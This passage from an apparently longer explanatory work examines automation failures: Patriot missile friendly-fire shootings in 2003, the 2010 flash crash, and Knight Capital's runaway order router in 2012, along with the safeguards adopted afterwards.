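A working IFF set would still have saved the Tornado. Ground crew had tested the set before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that did not trigger a cockpit warning, so the crew had no reason to use the RAF's procedure for returning without IFF. Planners had also drawn up the return routes without considering the Patriots' positions and range.

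The battery also lacked some codes and communications equipment. All coalition aircraft used two IFF modes, an encrypted one called Mode 4 and a simpler one called Mode 1. The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery, which may be why they never received the codes. If the Tornado's fault disabled both modes, the codes would have made no difference, though the board still counted their absence as a factor. Better communications would have mattered more, because the crew could have seen the wider air picture and probably recognised a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF set.

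The board estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the jet's path changed. Hawley puts the time at less than ten seconds. The difference matters for judging the crew because only the longer estimate leaves time for a radio call to the neighbouring battery. In either case, the crew believed that the missile was aimed at them and had been trained to fire early.

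Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and long-standing critic of the Patriot, doubted the official account. In The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), he argues that the battery's data recorder was evidently not running, so only the crew's word supports the claim that they queried the Tornado. He also asks how software could confuse a subsonic jet with a missile flying at twice the speed of sound. The board's finding about the broad criteria partly answers this question, but the published summary does not give the criteria.

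US Central Command, which ran the war, reached a narrower conclusion. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's IFF and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence but counted those rules among the causes.

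### The F-16 that fired back

A day later, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board says the pilot mistook the battery for an Iraqi one. A radar lock is often the last step before a launch, so the pilot had little time to find out whose radar it was.

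Pilots had come to fear Patriots by then. A Trench Art article about the F-16 incident quotes the military historian Benjamin Lambeth, who wrote that many allied pilots thought the Patriot more dangerous than any Iraqi missile. When a Patriot locked on, they dropped chaff (strips that confuse radar), manoeuvred hard and called controllers to have the lock broken. One F-16 pilot was openly glad that there was now one radar fewer to target them. These remarks show the mood among pilots, but they are not evidence that the pilot in the incident knew the radar was American, and the Air Force insisted that the pilot did not.

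The incident is a small example of a feedback loop. A Patriot's lock led a friendly pilot to launch the kind of weapon that Patriot crews were watching for. If the crew had seen it coming, the self-defence rules would have allowed them to fire while a friendly jet was nearby.

### The F/A-18 and the order to make ready

After the Tornado's loss, some units began to keep their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before each launch. The change also meant that a routine order to make a launcher ready now removed the last barrier to an automatic launch.

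On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier past Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the battalion command post, which entered the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The reports made everyone involved "increasingly confident" that they were tracking a missile.

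The officer directing the battle at the command post then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says this officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired. According to NBC News, the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, reported seeing two launches and tried to evade the missiles, but they destroyed his jet in less than ten seconds.

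According to the newspaper, the command post ordered the launch. But the official summary, in the passage quoted by NBC News, says the post ordered the battery to "launch status" and broke the procedure for doing so. This fits Hawley's version better.

It is also unclear what the radars detected. Central Command said both batteries mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference created a false track where there was no object. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the end of its flight, searched for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead. Either way, the second battery's report provided little independent confirmation, because it came from the same type of radar and software, and possibly from the same interference.

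False tracks were common enough to worry people at the time. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who travelled with a Patriot unit, described operators wondering whether the missiles on their screens were real, and a Raytheon technician running into a command post and shouting at the crew not to shoot. In *Blue On Blue* (2004), Riggs later investigated whether chronic faults in the newly upgraded system had contributed to White's death.

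An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at the command post for not aborting the missiles in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. They also had only a few seconds to act. Central Command eventually announced that it would discipline nobody.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

According to the Defense Science Board's figures, Patriots wrongly engaged about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties in 2003. There were 41,000 sorties and only nine incoming missiles, so two of the eleven engagements were wrong. The table illustrates how that share would change in a war with more missiles if the system engaged every missile and the rate of wrong engagements per sortie stayed the same. That rate describes a single war and is not a measured property of the system. It also treats the F/A-18 as a misclassified aircraft, although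 Hawley thinks the system fired at a false track.

| Enemy missiles | Friendly sorties | Wrong engagements | Share of engagements that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 41,000 | 2 | 18 per cent |
| 90 | 41,000 | 2 | 2 per cent |
| 900 | 41,000 | 2 | 0.2 per cent |

The same two aircraft are lost in each row, but a commander facing 900 missiles would probably accept the risk. With only nine missiles, the system could make no more than one mistake in about 450,000 sorties to bring wrong engagements down to 1 per cent.

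The illustration is also relevant to the Army's confidence after 1991. If wrong engagements happen independently and average two in a war of this size, about one such war in seven will have none. A war with close calls but no losses is therefore weak evidence that automatic mode is safe.

### Repairs during and after the war

The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, responded to the F/A-18's loss by barring them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before permission can be given, so the order effectively took the Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that needed stopping. Similar restrictions still applied when he wrote in 2017. Trench Art adds that commanders barred crews from using fully automatic mode and told pilots to rely on the unencrypted IFF mode, which worked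 more often.

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board could not understand why nobody had had the will to fix it. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) likewise described electronic identification as having "low reliability", and IFF faults have recurred since. The board also found that Patriots, radar aircraft and Aegis ships could not reliably share and match their tracks, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Finally, it judged the displays, software and largely automatic procedures poorly suited to the conditions of 2003. It asked for better IFF, protected return corridors for aircraft, and more operator control.

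The Army added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to explicitly approve each engagement. *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley's article in Armed Forces Journal, describes it as a replacement for keeping launchers on standby. With Weapon Safe on, making a launcher ready no longer lets the computer fire without approval, as it did in the F/A-18 shooting. Trainers also began to include incidents like those of 2003 and to teach operators how to question the computer's classifications. The head of RAF Strike Command asked for an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

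### The same errors in later tests

In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software meant to correct many of the faults of 2003. Hawley, whose team evaluated the human side of the test, reports without giving a count that simulated shootings of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent", as were the lost tracks and broken links that lead to them. The crews had also not met the performance goals of their preparatory training, so the test could not separate the software's faults from the crews' lack of skill. Test planners made events more predictable to compensate. The request to release the software to units mostly left out these problems.

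Hawley blames this partly on the way the Army handled test results. When a test revealed an equipment fault, the managers of the weapon programme had to submit a plan for correcting it. The independent evaluator had no power to demand such a plan from the commands in charge of training, so faults in training could go uncorrected.

The Pentagon's director of operational testing later concluded from another Patriot test that operating the system required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Hawley's team got good results when it tested a training method built on repeated practice with hard cases. According to the Armed Forces Journal article, units could then buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the method. It also kept moving people to other jobs before they became experts. In 2017 Hawley wrote that errors like those of 2003 still occurred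 in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

Most of this account comes from Hawley, who had spent decades arguing for more attention to operators. The testing director's finding supports him on training. The changes may have reduced the errors without eliminating them, but no published figures show whether they did.

### The case for automatic mode

Despite this record, Hawley still considers automatic operation necessary against a mass attack and does not want the Army to give it up. Even a single ballistic missile leaves too little time for a person to work through each step of an engagement. The Defense Science Board called the Patriot's missile defence in 2003 a "substantial success". Crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened defended areas, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Eight of the interceptions clearly worked and the ninth probably did. The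 Scud that got through at Dhahran killed more than nine times as many people as the Patriot's two shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 combined.

A battery can fire automatically at ballistic missiles and require approval for everything else, but this protects friendly aircraft only if the system classifies targets correctly. The batteries in the F/A-18 case were set this way, and the restriction could not protect the jet once the system wrongly reported a ballistic missile. A commander can instead switch to automatic mode only when many missiles are coming and few friendly aircraft are nearby. This works only if crews always know which mode they are in, and the officer at the command post apparently did not know this on 2 April.

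### How the Navy used a similar machine

The Navy's Aegis system has much the same capabilities as Patriot, including firing without human input. In a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn and colleagues compare the two to show how an organisation affects the use of a machine. An Aegis crew can separately switch on automatic IFF queries, automatic labelling and the automatic removal of false tracks. The crew can also have the system flag threats for people to engage, or let it fire by itself. In practice, several qualified sailors work to identify each track, and can do so by hand even when the ship is in an automatic mode. The Navy taught its crews that they were responsible and that equipment fails, whereas the Army made automatic engagement the default and drilled its crews in fixed routines.

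The Army later tried out a larger battalion command centre modelled on the combat information centre of a Navy Aegis cruiser, because it had accepted that two people in a van could no longer run an engagement properly. Hawley cites aircraft carriers as an example of the high-reliability organisations that La Porte's group studied, and says that Patriot units have never met that standard.

This does not show that the Navy's approach is safer overall. The Vincennes crew had an accurate machine and plenty of people, and still shot down an airliner. Ships also have more room for specialists than a Patriot van does, and in 2003 the Patriots faced ballistic missiles, which leave less time for discussion. There have been too few shootings by the Navy or Patriot crews to separate the effect of the organisation from that of the task.

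The two services also shared a dangerous rule. A 1991 Navy training manual, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, warned that IFF equipment might be faulty and advised sending aircraft to look at a silent contact. But if time was short, it said, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A ship's crew following that advice would also have fired on a Tornado whose IFF set had failed.

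## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes, with no news to explain it, and most of them recovered within another fifteen. Thousands of traders and programs belonging to competing firms were reacting to one another, sometimes within thousandths of a second. Two regulators investigated: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Their staffs' first report, *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), found no evidence of hacking or of a mistyped order.

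### Order books and fast traders

An electronic exchange keeps an order book, which lists people's offers to buy and sell, with the price and amount of each. Its computer matches the best prices first. A market is liquid if the book holds enough orders near the current price for someone to trade a large amount without moving the price much. When the buy orders at the best price run out, the next sale is at a lower price.

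The crash began in a futures contract called the E-mini. Futures are agreements to trade something at a later date, and the E-mini pays out according to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Each contract was worth roughly $55,000 that afternoon. A fund called SPY tracks the same index, but its shares trade on stock exchanges. If the E-mini becomes cheaper than SPY, arbitrage traders buy the E-mini and sell SPY, which normally keeps the two prices close.

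High-frequency traders use programs to buy and sell all day, usually holding very little at any moment. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues identified 16 such accounts among more than 15,000 that traded the E-mini. Those 16 did about a third of the trading in the three days before the crash. These traders often bought when someone wanted to sell and no other buyer had arrived yet, but no rule obliged them to keep doing so.

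### Portfolio insurance and the crash of 1987

Selling programs had already worsened the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by 22.6 per cent. Many big investors were using portfolio insurance, a strategy that sold stock index futures as prices fell to limit further losses. This could protect one fund, but when many funds followed similar formulas, their sales pushed prices down, which triggered more sales. A presidential task force documented portfolio insurers' heavy selling and recommended circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically when prices move too far or too fast. US exchanges introduced them in 1988. Economists still disagree about how much of the fall portfolio insurance caused, because prices also collapsed in countries where few investors used it.

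### From 2.32 to 2.51

The regulators' staffs published their full reconstruction of the crash in autumn 2010, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces most of its summary. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt on 6 May. By 2.30 p.m. in New York, the Dow was down about 2.5 per cent, and waiting buy orders for the E-mini had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

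At 2.32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The staffs did not name the company, but others identified it as Waddell & Reed, which said it had not intentionally disrupted the markets. The company could have hired a broker to find buyers or had its own traders enter the orders, but it chose a program set to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

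The time pressure came from how the company chose to sell. In an earlier sale of this kind, it combined manual trading with several programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2.32 | The fund's program starts selling; fast traders are among the first buyers and build up about 3,300 contracts |
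| 2.41 to 2.44 | Fast traders sell about 2,000 of those contracts; the E-mini and SPY each fall about 3 per cent |
| 2.45.13 to 2.45.27 | Fast traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another; the E-mini falls another 1.7 per cent |
| 2.45.28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, and the exchange pauses E-mini trading |
| 2.45.33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon starts to recover |
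| 2.45 to 3.00 | Some shares trade for a cent and others for $100,000 |
| 2.51 | The fund's program finishes |

The Dow lost nearly 1,000 points at its worst and ended the day 348 points down. In the last seconds before the pause, fast traders bought and resold the same contracts without adding much to what they held, which the staffs called a "hot-potato" effect. Buy orders in the book had by then fallen to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning.

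### A rule that follows volume

A program that sells a fixed share of volume makes sense if high volume means many people want to buy. But volume counts every trade, so if two programs sell the same contract back and forth ten times, volume rises by ten although nobody new wants to keep the contract.

In a hypothetical example, other traders exchange 10,000 contracts in the minute before the selling program starts. Their trading volume then doubles every minute because fast programs are passing the same contracts around.

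| Minute | Program sells | Others trade | Total volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 900 | 20,000 | 20,900 |
| 2 | 1,881 | 40,000 | 41,881 |
| 3 | 3,769 | | |

By the third minute, the program is selling more than four times as fast as in the first minute, but there are no more real buyers than before.

The program's own sales also add to the volume that it measures. Suppose that other traders exchange a steady $O$ contracts a minute for reasons of their own, and that each contract the program sells leads to $k$ further trades as it changes hands. If the program sells $S_t$ contracts in one minute, then in the next it sells

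$$S_{t+1} = 0.09\,\bigl(O + (1+k)\,S_t\bigr)$$

With $O$ at 10,000 and no further trades, sales settle at about 990 a minute. With five further trades per contract, they settle at about 1,960. With more than roughly ten, sales rise every minute until the program has sold everything or other traders stop responding.

No published study gives $k$ for 6 May. In the fifteen seconds before the pause, fast traders traded about 135 contracts for each one they added to their holdings, so $k$ could have been high. But they trade heavily every day, and much of that volume may have been unrelated to the fund's sales. The first table requires no assumption about $k$, only that volume rose, which it did. A price limit would have protected the fund whether or not $k$ was high, because the program would have stopped selling once the E-mini fell below the limit.

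### From futures to individual shares

Arbitrage traders spread the fall to the stock market. They bought the cheaper E-mini and sold SPY or the shares in the index, so by 2.45 SPY had fallen more than 6 per cent.

Many firms that normally stood ready to buy shares had set their systems to stop trading after an unusually sharp price move, and these systems all stopped at about the same time. The firms' staff had to work out whether the prices were real, how much they had lost and whether their computers could handle the volume. Some feared a catastrophe that they had not yet heard about. They also worried that if they bought a share at a very low price and resold it, the exchange might later cancel only the purchase, and they would have sold a share they did not own. Some firms offered worse prices, others went back to trading by hand in a few shares, and a significant number withdrew from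 the market.

Sell orders kept coming, including stop-loss orders, which small investors often use to sell a share automatically once its price falls to a set level. With the usual buyers gone, some of these orders were filled at stub quotes, which are absurdly low or high prices, such as one cent, that dealers post because they must always show a price. Dealers never expect anyone to accept them. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) repeats the example of the consulting firm Accenture, whose shares traded at $39.98 at 2.46, one cent at 2.49 and $39.51 by 2.50.

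Such prices were rare. Between 2.40 and 3.00 p.m., more than 98 per cent of the shares traded were sold within 10 per cent of their 2.40 p.m. price. That evening the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60 per cent away from the 2.40 p.m. price. Trades closer to that price stood, so an investor whose stop-loss order had sold at half price had to accept the loss. About 70 per cent of the securities with cancelled trades were exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares or other assets and trade like a single share.

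Late price data made it harder to judge what was happening. Aldrich's group found that the public record of SPY trades fell increasingly behind from about the start of the crash. Once some reports were 90 seconds late, they began to be labelled as delayed, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the data, then returned once they could see which prices were old. Alternatively, the rush of trading may have made some firms report late. The researchers called their observations preliminary and had not determined which explanation was right. The regulators' staffs did not think delays were the main cause of the crash, but their interviews convinced them that doubts about data had influenced traders.

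### How much the fund's order explains

The fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2.32 and 2.45. In those minutes, investors who were reducing their positions for the day, including the fund, sold over 80,000 more contracts than they bought, while investors who were building up positions bought only about 50,000. If the fund had not sold and everyone else had behaved the same way, the buying would have slightly exceeded the selling. The fund's order is therefore a plausible trigger, but other investors accounted for more than half of the selling, and some of the buyers came in only because the price had dropped.

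What happened after the pause suggests that the order alone does not explain the crash. The program sold its remaining 40,000 contracts by about 2.51. It sold some 6,700 a minute during the recovery, compared with 2,700 a minute during the fall, yet prices rose. The number of willing buyers evidently mattered at least as much as the speed of the selling.

Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the fund's program never sent orders designed to trade at once. If so, the program waited for buyers and did not directly push the price down. *The flash crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) examined the program's trades in detail. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, it found that about half of the program's orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price. This contradicts Nanex's claim, but the program was still less aggressive than the phrase "regardless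 of price" suggests.

Euromoney's *Securities trading* asks why the regulators never identified whoever sold 3,000 contracts in the burst that broke through the remaining buy orders. The head of one trading firm suspected that officials were under pressure to reach some conclusion and had glossed over the sale. This was a guess by an unnamed competitor in the same market, but a sale of that size would have mattered when the whole order book held buy orders for about a thousand contracts.

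Menkveld and Yueshen stress the breakdown of arbitrage, which they date to about 2.44.27, a minute before the pause. Arbitrage traders were then no longer passing the fund's sales on to the much larger pool of people who buy shares, so the fund had to rely on buyers in the futures market alone. They describe their evidence as suggestive. Aldrich's group offers a possible reason for the breakdown. In an ordinary market, an arbitrage trader's purchases and sales on each exchange soon balance out, but in a long one-way fall its positions keep growing until they reach the limit set by its bank or clearing firm.

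Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, accepted the staffs' account and still concluded there was "no one culprit". His statement, *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), describes a market in which sellers were already struggling to find buyers before the fund began selling. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence. The same program would probably have done much less damage in a market with as many buy orders as there had been that morning.

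### What the high-frequency traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues measured, second by second, how the fast traders' holdings moved with prices, and found no significant difference between the three days before the crash and the period when prices were falling. The 16 fast-trading accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. Slower dealers who also bought and sold throughout the day never held more than 1,500. Long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, which was several times more than the fast traders and slower dealers together were willing to hold. Arbitrage traders and others bought most of the difference.

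This finding indicates that the fast traders did not suddenly change their behaviour, but they may still have made the crash worse. On ordinary days, they did about 34 per cent of the selling by traders who accepted a waiting buyer's price. Among the last hundred contracts sold this way before the price dropped a step, their share rose to 55 per cent. They were very good at filling the last buy orders at a price before it dropped, and they did much the same on 6 May. This can speed up a fall when few buy orders are waiting, though it matters little when there are many.

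The comparison also treats more than thirteen minutes as a single period, so the frantic last fifteen seconds have very little effect on the result. The data include only completed trades, so they would not show a trader cancelling thousands of buy orders.

The agreement between the regulators' report and this study is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kirilenko worked at the CFTC and the staffs based part of their account on an early version of the same paper. Aldrich and colleagues provide a more independent check, since they bought the exchange's full record of orders, including those that never led to a trade. They judged the staffs' explanation consistent with the data. They also built a simulation in which a large sale could crash a market once too few slower traders remained. The simulation shows only that the explanation could work, and the researchers acknowledge that others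 could too.

### The case against Navinder Sarao

Five years after the crash, the US Department of Justice and the CFTC blamed it partly on Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London. They accused him of spoofing, which is misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. According to the charges, his program typically added sell orders for 600 contracts at each of four prices a little above the market. Other traders would see 2,400 more contracts for sale and might expect the price to fall. As the price fell, the program moved the orders so that nobody would fill them.

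The record of orders fits part of this. Before the crash, sell orders greatly outnumbered buy orders at some distance from the current price, though not close to it. But the order book had looked similar on several days in late April and early May, when no crash followed. Aldrich's group also estimated that 2,400 extra sell orders at those distances usually moved the price by at most about 0.0002 per cent over the next two minutes, whereas the market fell by 5 per cent in the crash. An expert for the government had found an effect of similar size in a comparable analysis and considered it statistically significant, but Aldrich's group could not rule out chance.

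An average over 34 mostly ordinary days may understate the effect such orders could have on an extraordinary day. The researchers could not rule out that some trading programs watched orders far from the current price and withdrew because of them. But they thought it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders had caused the crash or that he could have foreseen it. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but the cause of the crash remained disputed. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

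### Working programs in a failing market

The crash can be explained without assuming that any program malfunctioned. The table lists the main rules that traders' systems followed and how each affected the rest of the market.

| System or order | Its rule | Effect on 6 May |
|---|---|---|
| The fund's program | Sell 9 per cent of the last minute's volume | Sold faster when others traded more |
| High-frequency traders | Never hold more than a few thousand contracts | Soon resold what they had bought |
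| Arbitrage programs | Buy the cheaper of two matching products and sell the dearer | Carried the fall from futures to shares |
| Share dealers' systems | Stop trading after an extreme price move | Removed buyers when sellers needed them |
| Stop-loss orders | Sell once the price falls to a set level | Added sales as prices fell |
| Stub quotes | Always show some price | Let shares trade for a cent |

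Most of these rules protect the firm that uses them, provided the rest of the market carries on as usual. A trader with a limit of 4,000 contracts relies on someone else to buy the next 4,000, and a dealer who stops trading when prices look wrong relies on other dealers to stay. This works on most days, but it fails when many firms reach their limits or stop trading at once. Tests of each program on its own would have found nothing wrong, because the fault lay in how the programs affected one another, a kind of failure that Charles Perrow had called a normal accident.

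Several feedback loops ran at the same time. Higher volume made the fund sell faster, which added to volume. Lower prices set off stop-loss orders, much as they had triggered portfolio insurance sales in 1987. Falling prices also drove buyers away, and with fewer buy orders in the book, each further sale moved the price more.

Arbitrage also made the most obvious check on the E-mini's price, comparing it with SPY's, less reliable. SPY had fallen sharply too, but partly because arbitrage programs were copying the E-mini's fall, so the agreement between the two prices was poor evidence that shares were really worth less. The second Patriot battery's report of a missile in 2003 was similarly poor evidence that the missile was real.

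### Why a pause of five seconds helped

The E-mini's fall ended with an automatic pause. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the contract trades, has a rule called Stop Logic that is designed to detect an approaching chain of stop-loss orders. If the next trades would take the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points, or about 0.6 per cent, in either direction, the exchange's computer halts trading for five seconds. Traders can still place, change or cancel orders during the pause. The computer then holds an auction, as it does each morning, to find one price at which to reopen. The rule had been triggered several times before, including during the financial crisis of 2008.

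The five-second pause was too short for a person to find out why the market was falling, but long enough for a program to respond to hundreds of price changes. Orders for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange in New Jersey usually began to respond to a price change in Chicago within seven or eight thousandths of a second. During the pause, no new lower price could trigger another stop-loss order, and fast traders could not pass contracts on. Anyone who thought the E-mini was cheap could place a buy order without the price moving before it arrived.

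A pause helps only if it changes what people and programs do. If the same mixture of orders builds up during the pause, the auction will open at a lower price. According to MarketWatch, the regulators' staffs found that selling pressure eased during the five seconds and more buyers appeared. The pause can't have worked mainly by slowing the fund's program, because five seconds without trading takes only about a twelfth off a minute's volume, and the program sold faster afterwards.

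Aldrich and colleagues are less sure that the pause stopped the fall. The labels on late SPY trades appeared shortly after it, so the timing fits both explanations, and the pause may also have allowed the data to catch up. They also found that Nasdaq orders for SPY stopped responding to the E-mini after the pause and did not respond normally again until about 2.55. For roughly three minutes, buyers of SPY paid clearly more than the equivalent price in futures. The pause probably stopped the fall, but the market took another ten minutes to return to normal.

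The share dealers' own pauses had the opposite effect from the exchange's. When an exchange stops trading in a contract that trades nowhere else, buyers and sellers all wait, but when one dealer's system stops, sell orders keep arriving and there is one fewer buyer. The New York Stock Exchange's rule was an intermediate case, because it slowed trading in a share whose price was moving too fast while other exchanges continued to trade it. Some market participants told the regulators that sellers had gone to those exchanges and driven prices down further there, and others said the slower trading had brought in buyers.

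The market-wide circuit breakers, which dated from 1988, were not triggered. They required the Dow to fall by at least 10 per cent, and after 2.30 p.m. even a fall of that size would not have halted trading. Within five weeks of the crash, the SEC approved a trial rule that paused trading in a large company's shares on every US exchange at once.

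## Knight Capital and later market failures, 2012 to 2026

On 1 August 2012, a program at the American broker Knight Capital did something nobody at the firm wanted, and the staff took about 45 minutes to stop it. The programs that traded during the crash of 6 May 2010, by contrast, had mostly done what their owners intended. Knight handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The fullest account of its failure is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

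### An old program on the eighth server

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when a customer's order was complete.

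In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old Power Peg code at the same time, but a technician installed the new software on only seven of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written rule required a second person to do so.

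From 8.01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9.30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router.

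The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, involving 397 million shares in 154 companies and funds. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions.

The staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders still arrived with the flag, which now switched on Power Peg on those servers too.

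Knight had received a milder warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm restricted that one system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether it could stop mistaken orders from its other systems. NORAD had responded similarly after test data appeared on its screens in 1979, and a different fault caused its next false alarm.

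### Judging wrongly and failing to stop

A system that makes bad decisions and a system that nobody can stop have different faults, and repairing one does nothing for the other. A rough formula separates them:

$$\text{expected harm} = p \times v \times T$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the system goes wrong on a given day, $v$ is the harm it then does per second, and $T$ is the number of seconds until somebody or something stops it. Better software and more testing reduce $p$, a cap on the size or number of orders reduces $v$, and an automatic cut-off reduces $T$.

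Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, or $150 million a minute. The installation mistake was small and any firm might have made it, but it became ruinous because the trading continued for 45 minutes. By contrast, when a Patriot battery fired on a British Tornado in 2003, a single launch did all the harm, and stopping the system a minute later would not have saved the crew.

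Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected trades its systems could not match to a customer's order. At the average pace, the position would have passed it in about a second, so enforcing the limit could have shortened $T$ to almost nothing. But Knight had not connected the limit to the router, and it had no firm-wide limit that would block further orders. Senior staff saw the position growing soon after the opening, but their monitoring screen did not show the limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the trades came from. Nobody had told the technicians when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

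Since 2011, the SEC's market access rule had required brokers to have controls that block mistaken orders and orders beyond a set capital limit. In its own reviews, Knight had listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The firm agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule, but its market value fell by much more than that. According to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013), Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, and the firm later merged with a rival that had helped to rescue it.

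### Limits, bands, halts and tests

US regulators and exchanges now rely on four main safeguards, which act at different points.

| Safeguard | What triggers it | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | An order that is too large, badly priced or a duplicate, or that would take the firm past its capital limit | That order, before it reaches an exchange |
| Price band for one share | The best buying or selling price stays at the edge of the band for more than 15 seconds | Trading in that share everywhere in the US, for at least five minutes |
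| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 index falls 7, 13 or 20 per cent below the previous day's close | All US share trading, for 15 minutes at the first two levels and for the rest of the day at the third |
| System-testing rule | A change to the software, or a date in the calendar | Faulty software, before anyone uses it |

The exchanges began using the price bands in April 2013, according to the SEC. They centre each band on the share's average price over the last five minutes (Gerig and Murphy, 2016, *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*). In 2015 the band for large companies and heavily traded funds was 5 per cent either way for most of the day and 10 per cent just after the opening and just before the close. For most other shares it was twice as wide. The market-wide triggers are now lower than in 2010, and the crash of 6 May 2010, which took the S&P 500 down more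 than 8 per cent at its worst, would have set off the first one. Under SEC rules, the first two triggers do not apply after 3.25 p.m.

Only a pre-trade limit would have stopped Knight's error quickly. Price bands would have caught part of it. In 37 of the 154 shares, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10 per cent, but many of the others moved much less. A market-wide halt would not have helped, because Knight's purchases and sales nearly balanced and so had little effect on the index. Testing the new code might have found nothing, since it worked on every server that had it. In the United States, the main testing rule, Regulation SCI, was adopted in 2014 and covers exchanges and other central systems, but not ordinary brokers like Knight.

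### Two crashes without a general halt

Between 9.33 and 9.45 a.m. on 15 October 2014, the price of US government debt shot up and fell back. Five American agencies investigated the episode in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015). The yield on ten-year bonds, which falls when their price rises, dropped by 0.16 percentage points and then rebounded. Over the whole day it moved within a range of 0.37 points. Since 1998 the range had been wider on only three days, each time because of major policy news. The only notable news on 15 October was a slightly disappointing retail sales report, released more than an hour before the jump.

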